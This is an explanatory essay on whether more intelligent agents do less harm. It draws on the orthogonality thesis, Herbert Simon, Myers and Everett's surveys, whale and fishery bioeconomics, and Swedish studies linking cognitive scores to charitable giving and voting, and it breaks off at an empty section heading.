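# Whether greater intelligence leads agents to behave more wisely and avoid harm

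## What is in dispute when people say that smarter agents would do less harm?

Whether greater intelligence makes agents less harmful is an old question in moral philosophy, and research on artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Humans, the most intelligent agents to have dominated a planet so far, don't clearly support either answer. They clear forests, empty fisheries and kill farm animals by the billion, but they are also the only animals to have made rules against cruelty to other species.

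The simplest argument for optimism is that only humans came to think they should limit the harm they do to other creatures, and reasoning seems to have led them to that view. Other animals harm one another whenever it serves their needs, and nobody blames them for it. When humans fall short, the cause seems to be too little reasoning, or impulses left over from evolution. A mind that reasons better should therefore do less harm, and a machine without those impulses should do less still.

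### Who holds this view

*a quick thought about AI alignment*, a short post on an online forum, makes the case almost in these words. Its writer, a newcomer to the subject, called it "by no means a strong argument" and declined to defend it. One reply cited the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The same reply granted that anyone who believes moral facts can be discovered like other facts would expect a vastly superhuman AI to be more moral than people. The argument is also weak because it generalises from one species. Humans differ from other animals in language, institutions and wealth as well as in intelligence, and any of these might have produced the rules.

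Even so, the idea has roots in older philosophy. Socrates argued that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant grounded moral agency in rationality, as Myers and Everett note in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung writes that the link seems natural because a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, including moral reasoning and moral learning. He also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. In *Solace* (2025), Alan D. Thompson draws on years of work with gifted children and their families to argue that high intelligence generally goes with ethical depth.

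The macroeconomist Scott Sumner defended a version of this claim in 2025, in a conversation with the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares at the LessOnline gathering and in the Doom Debates podcast episode *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* He thinks agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will continue beyond the human level. He has also suggested that an AI that doesn't share its makers' values may have better ethics than one that does. His example is an AI built by Nazis, which he says would have more sympathy for Jews if it did not adopt its makers' values.

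*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a blog post in reply to Sumner, splits his claim in two. The first part is that agents who cooperate, under an ethical system at least as advanced as ours, will come to dominate the world. The blogger gives this a better than 90 per cent chance. The second is that those agents will count humans among the beings they cooperate with, and here the trend is less reassuring. People point to the widening of the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count, but they judge it by the standards they now hold, so a passing fashion would also look like progress. The blogger considers how humans treat cats and chickens. Growing human intelligence does not seem to have improved their treatment, growing wealth has improved it a little, and people who know the ethical case about factory-farmed chickens seem to respond mostly to cost. This is one person's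 impression, unsupported by measurements, but it does identify the gap in Sumner's argument, which is that agents can cooperate ever better with one another and still disregard the interests of weaker beings.

### Three views of a skipper's sonar

Suppose the skipper of a fishing trawler installs better sonar. It now shows him where the shoals are, how large they are and whether they are thinning.

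One view, which may be called the limitation view, is that harm comes mainly from too little foresight or reasoning, so a more capable agent would do less harm. For example, a skipper who is overfishing a bay because he can't tell how few fish are left would fish less if he could see the stock shrinking each season, and he would still have a living in ten years. The argument from human rules against cruelty extends the same reasoning to morality.

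The power view is that harm grows with intelligence, because intelligence enlarges what an agent can do to others. With new sonar, for example, a skipper can catch fish that he could not find before. The physicist Michael Nielsen supports part of this view in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), where he writes that deeper understanding leads to technologies with more power both to improve the world and to damage it. The full power view also needs a reason why the damage should outgrow the improvement. *Quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence*, another forum post, offers a case. In 1379 a court in Burgundy tried a herd of pigs for trampling a child, executed three and pardoned the rest. The post estimates that people killed 1.48 billion pigs in 2025. Medieval Burgundians ate pork too, so the comparison is little evidence that attitudes toward pigs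 changed, but the scale of the killing did grow, as the power view predicts.

On the independence view, intelligence makes an agent more effective but doesn't determine whether it does good or harm. Suppose one skipper wants to fish the bay for thirty years and then hand the boat to his daughter, so he uses the sonar to decide when to stop. Another, equally skilled, wants to clear his debts by Christmas and sell up, so he uses the same sonar to take all the fish. Predicting the state of the bay requires knowing what the skippers want and what incentives they face.

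These views compete as generalisations. In a particular harbour any of them might be right.

### Terms that need keeping apart

The sonar example is imperfect because sonar is equipment. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, predict and find effective means across many kinds of problem, and studies of people usually measure it by a score on cognitive tests. *Capability* is what an agent can bring about, which depends on tools, resources and position as well as on intelligence. A dull skipper with sonar may catch more fish than a clever one without it. Similarly, people in 2025 can kill far more pigs than people in 1379 could, but they need not be born cleverer for that to be true. Much of the evidence people offer for the power view is about capability, and it is hard to tell how much of that capability comes from intelligence.

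*Instrumental rationality* is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an online essay, gives the example of a woman who wants to give her sister penicillin. She wants her sister to live for its own sake, but she wants to give the penicillin only because she expects it to cure her sister's pneumonia, and she would lose interest in it if she learned that it did not work.

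*Wisdom* is sound judgement about what to pursue and how to pursue it, including awareness of one's own ignorance and regard for long-term effects and for others. Some of the dispute is about whether being intelligent includes being wise. For Aristotle, a fully rational person also chose the right ends, with the help of practical wisdom. According to *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, rationality since Hobbes and Hume has meant only finding the best means to any end, wise or unwise. If "intelligent" is used in the older sense, smarter agents do less harm more or less by definition. In the narrower sense, whether intelligence brings wisdom is an open question, which psychologists have studied.

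### Simon on what reason can do

One chapter of Herbert Simon's *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) contains some of the best support for both the limitation view and the independence view. Simon received the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how people in organisations make decisions.

Simon began with the textbook model of a perfectly rational chooser. Such a chooser has a number for how good every possible future would be, a complete list of options, and a probability for each option's possible outcomes. It then picks the option with the highest expected value. Simon thought that nobody could apply this model to real life, even with bigger computers. People instead have *bounded rationality*. They choose with limited information, time and computing power, so they rely on rules of thumb or settle for an option that is good enough. They deal with one problem, or a few, at a time.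 Someone buying a car does not also weigh next week's dinners and all his savings. People's choices may be inconsistent, and a person may take whichever of two acceptable options turns up first.

A mind with limited attention easily overlooks harm. A skipper busy with the engine, the weather and the bank may not think about the slow decline of a fish stock. Simon's own example was *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. Ecologists and other biologists already knew of the problem, but Carson presented it in a way that aroused strong feeling, and readers could not put it out of their minds. This partly supports the limitation view, since the public had failed to think about the problem. But on Simon's account, emotion made people think about it, and more reasoning power might only have helped them with whatever they were already attending to.

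In the same chapter, Simon called reason a gun for hire, available to any goal, good or bad. He argued that no accepted rule of inference leads from premises solely about what *is* the case to a conclusion about what *should* be done, so at least one premise must contain a "should". He recommended the disagreeable exercise of reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as if preparing for a debate. If one accepts the book's supposed facts, much of what the Nazis did turns out to be fairly consistent with the aim of security and welfare for Germans. The faults lay in the false facts and in the values, above all in how sharply Hitler divided the "we" whose welfare counted from a "they" to whom anything might be done. Simon concluded that the main defence against Nazism was contrary beliefs about the facts, together with contrary values, and that reason could not have played that role. If he was right, Aaronson's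 scientists may have turned away from Nazism because they knew more or valued different things, and their reasoning power would explain less than it seems to.

Simon did think that reasoning can correct most of the "shoulds" people utter, because most of them are instrumental. "Live within your income," for example, is bad advice for a student who could finish a degree by borrowing. So a more intelligent agent may well revise many of its goals. The independence view requires only that its final goals can stay the same.

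### How common the intuition is

Myers and Everett tested whether ordinary people expect more intelligent agents to be more moral. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, and registered their plans for each in advance. In one study, 695 British adults read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found the agent extremely intelligent, and others that experts had found its intelligence very low. Participants who read about the intelligent agent expected it to be more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI.

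Earlier participants may have meant only that a clever agent would understand moral rules, so the researchers asked later participants separately about moral competence (knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, justifying an action) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). They told these participants to think of intelligence purely as instrumental rationality, the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. Intelligence raised the ratings of both, though it raised competence more, as one would expect. When participants read that a breakthrough had turned a very unintelligent agent into a superhumanly intelligent one, the moral motivation they expected rose by about one standard deviation for the AI and half a standard deviation for Tom.

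The answers about danger were less consistent. In one study, participants thought the improved AI was slightly less dangerous than before. In the last study, which asked 365 people directly what the breakthrough would change, participants expected Tom and OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. It seems that many people lean towards both the limitation view and the power view.

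This is evidence that the intuition is widespread, at least among British volunteers online. The participants were judging imaginary characters described in a few sentences, and they knew little about them except how intelligent they were. Their judgments are not evidence for or against the intuition itself, and Myers and Everett note that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes.

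### Foreseeing, caring and acting

The distinction between competence and motivation is useful well beyond opinion research, because arguments about smart agents and harm tend to combine several questions. One is whether the agent foresees the harm, and another is whether it cares. A third is whether an agent that both foresees and cares can act on its concern when others do not.

Intelligence has the clearest claim to improve foresight, since prediction is part of what the word means. It is harder to show that intelligence makes an agent care about the harm it foresees. A skipper may know precisely how many dolphins his nets will drown and accept their deaths as part of doing business. Myers and Everett mention psychopaths, some of whom are highly intelligent and understand moral norms well but feel no motivation to follow them. Caring also has to be about someone in particular. A skipper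 who spares the fish for his daughter's sake cares about her, and the fish benefit only while her interests coincide with theirs.

Acting can fail for a reason outside the agent. Suppose ten boats share the bay. An extra tonne of fish today is worth £100 to the skipper who lands it, but costs the fleet £300 in future catches, shared equally at £30 per boat. Each skipper is therefore £70 better off for landing the extra tonne, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten land it, each gains £100 and loses £300. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does. A skipper who understands the damage and cares about it can hold back, but if the others carry on, he gives up £70 and prevents only one of the ten extra tonnes from being caught. To do better he needs something that binds the other boats as well, such as a quota, and understanding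 the damage does not by itself give him the means to get one.

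## Is the overuse of nature a mistake, a result of incentives, or what the users want?

The ten skippers who share a bay overfish because each of them gains £70 from an extra tonne, whatever the others do. But a skipper with a bay to himself might empty it too, either because he misjudges how fast fish breed or because he judges it correctly and prefers the money now. Someone who saw only the empty bay could not tell whether incentives, a mistake or the skipper's preferences had caused it, and extra intelligence would have a different effect in each case.

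In a simple economic model, mistakes, incentives and users' preferences can all lead to overuse of the same animals. Whales are the example here because the field's best-known result is about them.

Suppose the sea can support at most 150,000 whales. Biologists call this limit the carrying capacity, K. When whales are few, their number grows by a rate r of 5 per cent a year. As the sea fills up, food becomes scarcer and growth slows, until it stops at 150,000. If there are x whales, the number added in a year is

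F(x) = rx(1 − x/K).

A stock of 30,000 whales grows by 1,200 a year, a stock of 75,000 by 1,875, and a stock of 120,000 by 1,200 again. So whalers could take 1,875 whales a year forever from a stock of 75,000, which is the largest catch that any stock size can sustain. Fisheries managers call this catch the maximum sustainable yield.

### A sole owner who does the sums

Suppose one owner has the sole right to hunt whales. Each whale sells for £10,000, and we assume for now that catching it costs nothing. The owner wants money, but values it less next year than now. His *discount rate*, d, is the yearly rate at which he marks down future benefits. At 2 per cent, £102 next year is worth £100 to him today. A business would normally set d to the return its money could earn elsewhere.

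Every whale is then an investment. If the owner kills it, he can put £10,000 in the bank and earn d. If he leaves it, it adds to the growth of the stock, but it adds less as the sea fills up. The exact amount is r(1 − 2x/K), which is the slope of the growth formula. He does best to keep killing while the bank pays more and to stop when the two returns are equal, which happens at

x = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

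A perfectly patient owner, with a discount rate of zero, keeps 75,000 whales. At 2 per cent he keeps 45,000, and at 5 per cent he keeps none. *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management* (Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh, 2009) shows that an owner who plans for a fixed number of seasons should follow the same formula in every season but the last, and then sell whatever remains.

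Whether an owner earns more by killing all his whales or by keeping some depends on the interest rate. An owner who starts with 150,000 whales and kills 105,000 at once banks £1.05 billion. At 2 per cent, that money earns £21 million a year, and the 45,000 survivors supply 1,575 whales a year, worth another £15.75 million, for a total of £36.75 million a year. Killing every whale would earn him only £30 million a year in interest. At 5 per cent, killing them all earns £75 million a year, while keeping 45,000 earns £68.25 million. University of Houston's *Economics of Environment*, a radio talk, applies the same arithmetic to an imaginary company that kills every blue whale in 1960 and then earns more from the interest than it could by whaling.

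In 1973, Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, concluded that the owner of a wild stock "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". The result was unwelcome to anyone who hoped that private ownership would protect wild stocks. It contradicted a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, which had concluded that a sole owner would never push a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high his discount rate, as Munro and Sumaila recount in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (2015).

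His exact condition is stricter than the 5 per cent in the whale example. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes the condition that extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum reproductive potential, which for these whales means more than 10 per cent. Munro and Sumaila add a second requirement, that even the last animal must sell for more than it costs to catch.

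The factor of two is there because Clark allowed for hunting costs. If whales become harder to find as they become rarer, a whale left in the sea benefits the owner in two ways, by breeding and by making the others cheaper to catch. The return from breeding can't exceed r. The return from cheaper hunting can't exceed r either, provided that even the last whale is worth catching and the cost curve flattens out as whales become more plentiful. So under those conditions, if the interest rate is above 2r, the owner always makes more by catching every whale and banking the money. Between r and 2r the answer depends on the hunting costs, and if hunting costs nothing, any interest rate above r is enough.

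### When the last whales are expensive

Now suppose that catching a whale costs £300 million divided by the number of whales in the sea. That is £2,000 per whale in a full sea and £10,000, the whole of the price, when 30,000 are left. The owner's rule gains a second term:

F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = d.

Here p is the price of a whale and c(x) is the cost of catching one. F′(x) is the return from breeding, as before, and the second term is the saving on hunting costs divided by the profit on one whale. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the two sides are equal at about 55,500 whales, where an extra whale returns 1.3 per cent a year through breeding and 3.7 per cent through cheaper hunting.

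| Discount rate | Best stock if hunting is free | Best stock if costs rise as whales grow scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 90,000 |
| 2% | 45,000 | 72,400 |
| 5% | 0 | 55,500 |
| 10% | 0 | 43,500 |
| No regard for the future | 0 | 30,000 |

No owner in the right-hand column hunts the whales to extinction. A fully patient owner now keeps 90,000 whales, more than the level of maximum sustainable yield, because whales cost less to catch when there are more of them. A completely impatient owner stops hunting at 30,000, because catching the next whale would cost more than it would earn.

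Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, replied to a model by the economist Vernon Smith in which slow-breeding species could go extinct even under the best management. Sinn argued that if the cost of a catch rises without limit as the stock vanishes, the last few animals are never worth catching, however slowly the species breeds. Sinn gave two exceptions. Animals that herd together, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay cheap to catch down to the last shoal. And some species need a minimum number of animals to survive. If that number is higher than the smallest stock worth hunting, profitable hunting can wipe out the species even though the last few animals would have been too expensive to chase.

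The size of the starting stock matters too. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) found that a stock only slightly above its minimum viable size takes so long to rebuild that an owner may do better to kill it off at once, even at a low discount rate. If there is no such minimum and the discount rate is above the species' growth rate, she found that the owner does best by wiping out a small stock, while a large one can be safe. In her model, unlike the simple one, each extra whale landed in a season is worth less than the one before, so nobody gets full price for 150,000 whales at once.

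Economists still disagree about how often real fisheries meet Clark's conditions. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn studied two Pacific tuna species and Australia's tiger prawns and orange roughy, and found that profits turned negative long before the fish ran out. Once the stocks had recovered to the target, boats needed 20 to 30 per cent less effort to catch the same amount or slightly less.

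Clark and his colleagues objected in 2010 that a private owner might still profit most by exterminating a fish stock. Grafton's side answered, in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, that nobody can presume this, even for a slow-breeding species and a much higher discount rate. Clark's side then showed that the result depends on how the catch responds to fishing effort and to the size of the stock. If 1 per cent more of both raises the catch by more than 1 per cent, extermination never pays, at any discount rate. Otherwise, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it pay. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton's own estimates put one of the fisheries exactly on the borderline, where extermination can pay. Both sides can be right, because the dispute is about the costs of catching particular species. Clark's result is best read as a warning that a private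 owner who calculates correctly won't necessarily conserve the stock.

### What the owner wants

The owner who kills all the whales at a discount rate of 5 per cent has made no mistake. He correctly predicted how fast the whales would breed and chose the best means to his goal. A more intelligent owner with the same goal, costs and opportunities would do the same, perhaps sooner.

A high discount rate is sometimes itself a failure to think about the future. Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, write that people neglect long-term costs either from ignorance or because they discount heavily, and that discounting is partly an ethical matter. More intelligence should reduce the ignorance, but it is less clear that it would lower the discount rate, especially for a business whose rate is the return on its other investments. If its managers learn to earn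 10 per cent elsewhere instead of 5, the optimal stock in the table falls from 55,500 whales to 43,500.

Perrings and Kinzig also point out that Clark's conclusion about blue whales assumed that their value would not rise fast enough to make up for their slow breeding. If the price of a whale rises by 3 per cent a year, a whale left in the sea earns its owner that increase in addition to the gain from breeding. If hunting cost nothing, an owner with a 5 per cent discount rate would then keep 45,000 whales instead of none. Foresight can help here, since an owner who doesn't expect the price to rise will sell too soon.

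So far the owner has cared only about money. Suppose he also likes whales to exist, and would pay £300 a year for each one alive. This adds 3 per cent of a whale's price to the yearly return from leaving it alone. In the free-hunting case with a 5 per cent discount rate, this too raises his best stock from zero to 45,000. If he would pay £1,000 a year, he never kills a whale. The stock he chooses therefore ranges from 0 to 150,000 depending on how much he values living whales, even though his intelligence, his beliefs about whales and his discount rate stay the same.

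Economists use the term "existence value" for the pleasure people get from knowing that something, such as whales, exists. Munro and Sumaila expect private owners to give it very little weight, because everybody gets this pleasure and the owner can't charge for it. A government might count it, and might also use a lower discount rate than a firm would. A market in whaling rights could have a similar effect by letting conservationists buy the rights and leave them unused. In a model of such a market, *Bioeconomic Models and Sustainable Use of Marine Resources* finds that conservationists would most likely buy out the whalers.

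Values also make a large difference in applied work. In *Bioeconomics and the Bowhead Whale*, Conrad (1987) calculated the best stock of bowheads for the Indigenous people who hunt them, assuming that they benefit both from killing whales and from having whales in the sea. The best stock ranged from about 4,000 to 13,500 whales, depending on the weight given to the living stock, the discount rate and the whales' population dynamics.

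### A sea that nobody owns

If no one owns the whales and anyone can hunt them, more ships arrive as long as a whale costs less to catch than it sells for. They stop arriving when the profit is gone, which in the example happens at 30,000 whales. The economist H. Scott Gordon set out this model in 1954. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the general problem famous in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which describes herders who each add animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it.

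Open access is bad for the whalers too, because they spend twice as much as the fully patient owner would and catch a third fewer whales. With a population of 30,000 whales, the fleet catches 1,200 a year and spends all of its £12 million revenue doing so. The owner, with a population of 90,000, would catch 1,800 a year for £6 million and keep £12 million in profit.

The whale stock settles at 30,000 however clever or far-sighted each whaler is, because that number depends only on the price and the cost of hunting. As in the shared bay, a whaler who holds back achieves little, since another ship will probably take the whale he spares. An owner who cared nothing about the future would also end up with 30,000 whales, an equivalence the economist Anthony Scott recognized in 1955. Competition can therefore make patient people behave exactly like impatient ones, so the state of the stock is poor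 evidence of what they want.

Whalers took almost 30,000 blue whales in the 1930–31 season, and by 1970 some estimates put the number left as low as 600, according to Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* (1970). The article criticised the whaling nations for their short-term outlook. They may well have had one, but competition for the same whales would have given them reason to hunt this way even without it. Bowheads suffered a similar decline when anyone could hunt them. *Bioeconomics and the Bowhead Whale* estimates that there were between 11,000 and 18,000 bowheads in 1848, and probably between 1,000 and 3,500 adults by 1914.

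Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, used the same reasoning to explain the loss of the mammoth and the mastodon. They were easy to hunt, valuable when dead and slow to breed, and nobody owned them, so hunters had little reason to avoid waste. Smith also compared unrestricted hunting with the best possible hunting to interpret the conservationist ethics and controls of later hunting peoples. If he was right, some moral rules about nature began partly as solutions to an incentive problem.

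One remedy for overuse is to give the resource an owner. The essay *Whales for sale* suggests exclusive licences to hunt whales, perhaps run by the United Nations, and notes that cows and chickens, which have owners, are in no danger of extinction. But a caged hen benefits little from the survival of her species. In the whale example, the patient owner keeps three times as many whales alive as there would be under open access, but also kills 600 more every year. Whether he does less harm depends on whether harm means depleting a population or killing animals.

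Hardin thought the ruin of an unregulated commons was inevitable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected field studies of people who had avoided it, many of them in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers who had been fighting over the best spots listed the sites, cast lots for them each September and moved along one site a day. Ostrom saw no sign that they then built too many boats. According to Struben, she later argued for adaptive policies that users organise for themselves.

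These users could make their own rules without first becoming less selfish. They needed to know who was entitled to use the resource, and they had to be able to watch one another and punish cheats. They also met season after season, which gives people a reason to cooperate, as in game theory's repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whaling fleets on the high seas had few of these advantages, and Ostrom's own cases include failures. Her evidence refutes the claim that a commons must end in ruin, but it doesn't show how often users succeed. It also suggests that intelligence could help, since cleverer whalers may be better at inventing a rule that all can accept and enforce.

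What users want affects whether they need such rules. In a computer simulation in *Triggering the tragedy* (Madsen, 2024), fishers whose goals were easy to satisfy avoided overfishing without any management, and imposing quotas on them brought on the tragedy of the commons. Because the fishers were simulated, the result shows only that this can happen. It still helps correct Gordon's model, in which everyone keeps hunting as long as they can make any profit.

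### Owners who get it wrong

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, tested whether people mismanage nature even when incentives are right. The experiment gave 83 people, most of whom worked in Norwegian fisheries, a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Each had exclusive rights to their own stock, so nobody could gain by racing a rival. On average, they still built 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed and left the stock 15 per cent below its best level.

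Moxnes thought they had probably misperceived feedback, meaning how their own decisions changed the stock they would later depend on. The whale example shows how easily this can happen. An owner who wants to reduce a full sea of 150,000 whales to 90,000 has a surplus of 60,000 to take. A fleet that lands 6,000 a year will be busy for about twelve years and will look the right size throughout. Once the surplus is gone, the sea yields 1,800 a year and 70 per cent of the ships are idle. Ships are hard to sell by then, so the owner is tempted to keep them hunting.

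In a simpler task, Hey and colleagues gave 121 people at university laboratories in Italy and the Netherlands each sole control of a growing stock for 100 rounds. The instructions used the words "units" and "savings" and didn't mention fish, in case pity affected anyone's choices. The stock grew by the same formula as the whales, with a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a growth rate of 1.5. Harvesting was free and the discount rate was zero. The best plan was to take 500 units immediately, then 375 every round, and everything left at the end.

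Some participants knew the exact size of the stock, while others saw a figure that could be up to 25 per cent off. Some had a calculator that showed how the stock would grow after any harvest, and others had to work this out from experience. People with both kinds of information collected 87 per cent of the possible total on average, and people with neither collected 40 per cent. Knowing how the stock grew raised the average by about 28 percentage points, and knowing its size raised it by about 21.

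Hardly anyone seemed to calculate the best plan. About a third tried to hold either the stock or the harvest steady. Another 45 per cent alternated between heavy harvests and periods of recovery, which makes sense in some fisheries but gained them nothing here. And 17 per cent took almost nothing for most of the game, perhaps because they assumed that a bigger stock always grows faster, though a full one doesn't grow at all. Simon expected minds with limited time and computing power to use rules of thumb like these.

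Better reasoning would have helped a great deal. The researchers wrote a simple search rule for a person who knows the size of the stock but not how it grows. The rule lowers the stock by a tenth at a time until growth falls, then steps back and tries again with steps half as large. It collects 98.6 per cent of the possible total, while people with the same information averaged 66 per cent. For people with neither kind of information, a more elaborate rule collects about 85 per cent, so some of their loss came from missing facts that reasoning could not have supplied.

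Many people in this experiment harvested too little. Among those with no good information, 27 out of 30 left more units in place than the best plan required. In the other three groups, 39 people mostly overharvested and 52 mostly underharvested. Most earlier experiments had found overharvesting more common. Hey and colleagues suggest that theirs may differ because it started with a full stock and let people set the harvest directly. People can therefore overuse or underuse nature by mistake, and which they do seems to depend on the details of the task.

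Education does not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a study published in 2007, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. The level rises whenever emissions exceed what oceans and plants remove, even if emissions are falling, just as a bathtub keeps filling while water flows in faster than it drains. Most of the students believed that the level could stay constant while emissions remained above removals. People who think this will expect a modest cut in emissions to stop the build-up, and will see less reason to act early.

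These students would score well on almost any cognitive test, so ordinary human cleverness is evidently not enough. Yet the problem needs only subtraction, and a person who draws the bathtub or runs a simulation can get it right. Hey and colleagues cite earlier work by Brekke and Moxnes in which such decision aids could improve how people manage a resource.

### What cleverer whalers would do

More intelligence should remove errors like these, but the correction would help the whales only if the error had been harming them and the owner wanted to keep them. Under the formula, an owner with free hunting and a 5 per cent discount rate who wrongly believes that his whales multiply by 7 per cent a year would keep about 21,000. If he learned the true, lower rate, he would kill them all.

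The effect of intelligence under open access is easier to predict, and it is mostly bad. If whalers learn to find whales at half the cost, the open-access stock falls from 30,000 to 15,000. A fully patient owner with the same discovery cuts his stock only from 90,000 to 82,500, because he still wants whales to be plentiful. The same discovery therefore does far more damage where nobody owns the whales, and it can also push a species past the point of recovery. *Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979) found that whether a species dies out depends on how its minimum viable population compares with the smallest population worth hunting. If whales need a population of 10,000 to survive, they are safe at the original costs but not once costs fall by more than two-thirds.

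Foresight can also do damage. Governments sometimes pay owners to scrap surplus fishing boats. As Munro and Sumaila explain, Clark and his colleagues showed that owners who expect such a scheme will buy more boats now, because they know the state will share the loss later. The expected payment works like a subsidy for building surplus boats, and a short-sighted fisher would not respond to it.

The limitation view fits best where someone has both the power and a reason to protect a stock. Norway's spring-spawning herring collapsed in the early 1970s, and the survivors stayed in Norwegian waters, so Norway could act much as a sole owner would. It closed the fishery for 20 years, which was easier because the boats and crews could easily move to other work. Per Sandberg of the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries later assessed the ban on catching small herring against the rule that grew out of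 Clark's work. He judged the ban a sound investment that had required a great deal of patience.

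## Do more intelligent people do less damage to the environment and to others?

In the whale model, an owner's values stayed the same however intelligent he became. Real people differ in both intelligence and values, and the two may be correlated. If people who score higher on cognitive tests also tend to care more about strangers or the climate, that would support the limitation view with evidence that the whale model can't provide.

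### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

Nearly every young man in Sweden used to take an intelligence test for the army. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) matched the scores of 1.2 million men, born between 1951 and 1979, with official records of what they did decades later. The men took the test at about 18. It covered logic, words, spatial reasoning and technical comprehension, and they had a reason to try because a high score led to a better posting.

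The two economists looked at three kinds of prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others: giving at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015, voting in the 2009 European Parliament election, and living in a household that owned an "eco-friendly" car. Such a car could run on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity. The data came from tax, election and vehicle records, so people could not exaggerate their own good behaviour.

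According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*, men who scored one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability (15 points on an IQ scale) were 40 per cent more likely to give to charity, 31 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to own an eco-friendly car. These are relative increases, which can sound larger than the absolute ones. In Elinder and Erixson's 2023 draft of the same paper, where the percentages for men differ from these by a point at most, giving rises from about 17 men in a hundred to 24, voting from 43 to 55, and car ownership only from 12 to 14.

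A link like this can arise without intelligence making anyone kinder. Parents who read to their children and give to charity may raise children who do well on tests and also give to charity. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor influences two things and makes them look more closely connected than they are. Income, neighbourhood, genes and lead exposure could all be confounders.

Twin brothers usually share their parents, school and neighbours, so the published study compared brothers within 5,786 pairs to remove the effect of whatever they had in common. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that the higher-scoring brother was still more likely to give and to vote, though the comparison removed about half of the original link. The home therefore does not explain all of the link. The table shows the draft's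 estimates, which used 5,890 pairs.

| Rise in likelihood per standard deviation | All men | Between twin brothers | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% | 22% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% | 16% |
| Eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% | 6% (not significant) |

Some confounding probably remains. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and dates of birth, so the pairs include fraternal twins, who differ genetically as much as other brothers do. *Learning to give*, a study of siblings in Wisconsin, found that both genes and family background contribute to the link between education and prosocial behaviour. Whatever made one twin score higher than the other could also have affected their later behaviour. An illness in infancy, for example, could lower a boy's score and make him less likely to vote 30 years later.

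The car result is the only one about the environment, and it is the weakest. Between brothers, the draft's estimate hardly shrank but was barely statistically significant, and the published version's was not significant. The expected difference was about two cars per hundred households, which is hard to tell from chance with fewer than 6,000 pairs. A wife's car also counted as her husband's. The draft's sample of women is even smaller, at 3,223, and is unusual because women enlisted voluntarily. Their estimate of 0.9 percentage points is compatible both with no link and with one as strong as the men's 1.7 points. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about pollution, since the register records who owned a car that could run on ethanol, but not how far they drove it or whether they filled it with petrol.

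### Caring more or coping better

Elinder and Erixson list several reasons why intelligence might lead to prosocial behaviour. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested in 1981 that ethical reasoning is a side effect of evolved intelligence. More intelligent people may also understand better what others need. Or they may give more without caring more, either because they can easily earn the money back or because giving is a way to show off their ability.

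Among 581 men who answered a survey, those with higher ability scores described themselves as somewhat more altruistic, by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. In the published study, education explained part of the link between ability and prosocial behaviour, but income did not.

Elinder's *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, the final report on a grant awarded in 2019, suggests another explanation. It describes related research on Covid-19 vaccination, which also protects other people. Swedes with higher scores got vaccinated sooner and in greater numbers, and again this was true between twin brothers. But the gap almost disappeared where people received a pre-booked appointment. So most of those who had lagged behind were apparently willing to have the vaccine, and the difference was in arranging an appointment.

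The same may be true of cars. *Human Frictions in the Transmission of Economic Policy* describes a Finnish scheme that paid people €1,500 to trade in an old car for an eligible newer one, but they had to find out about it and complete the paperwork. Among owners of eligible old cars, those with the highest cognitive ability were twice as likely to use the scheme. This fits the independence view, since skill with paperwork would also help with a harmful project.

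### Climate beliefs and climate conduct

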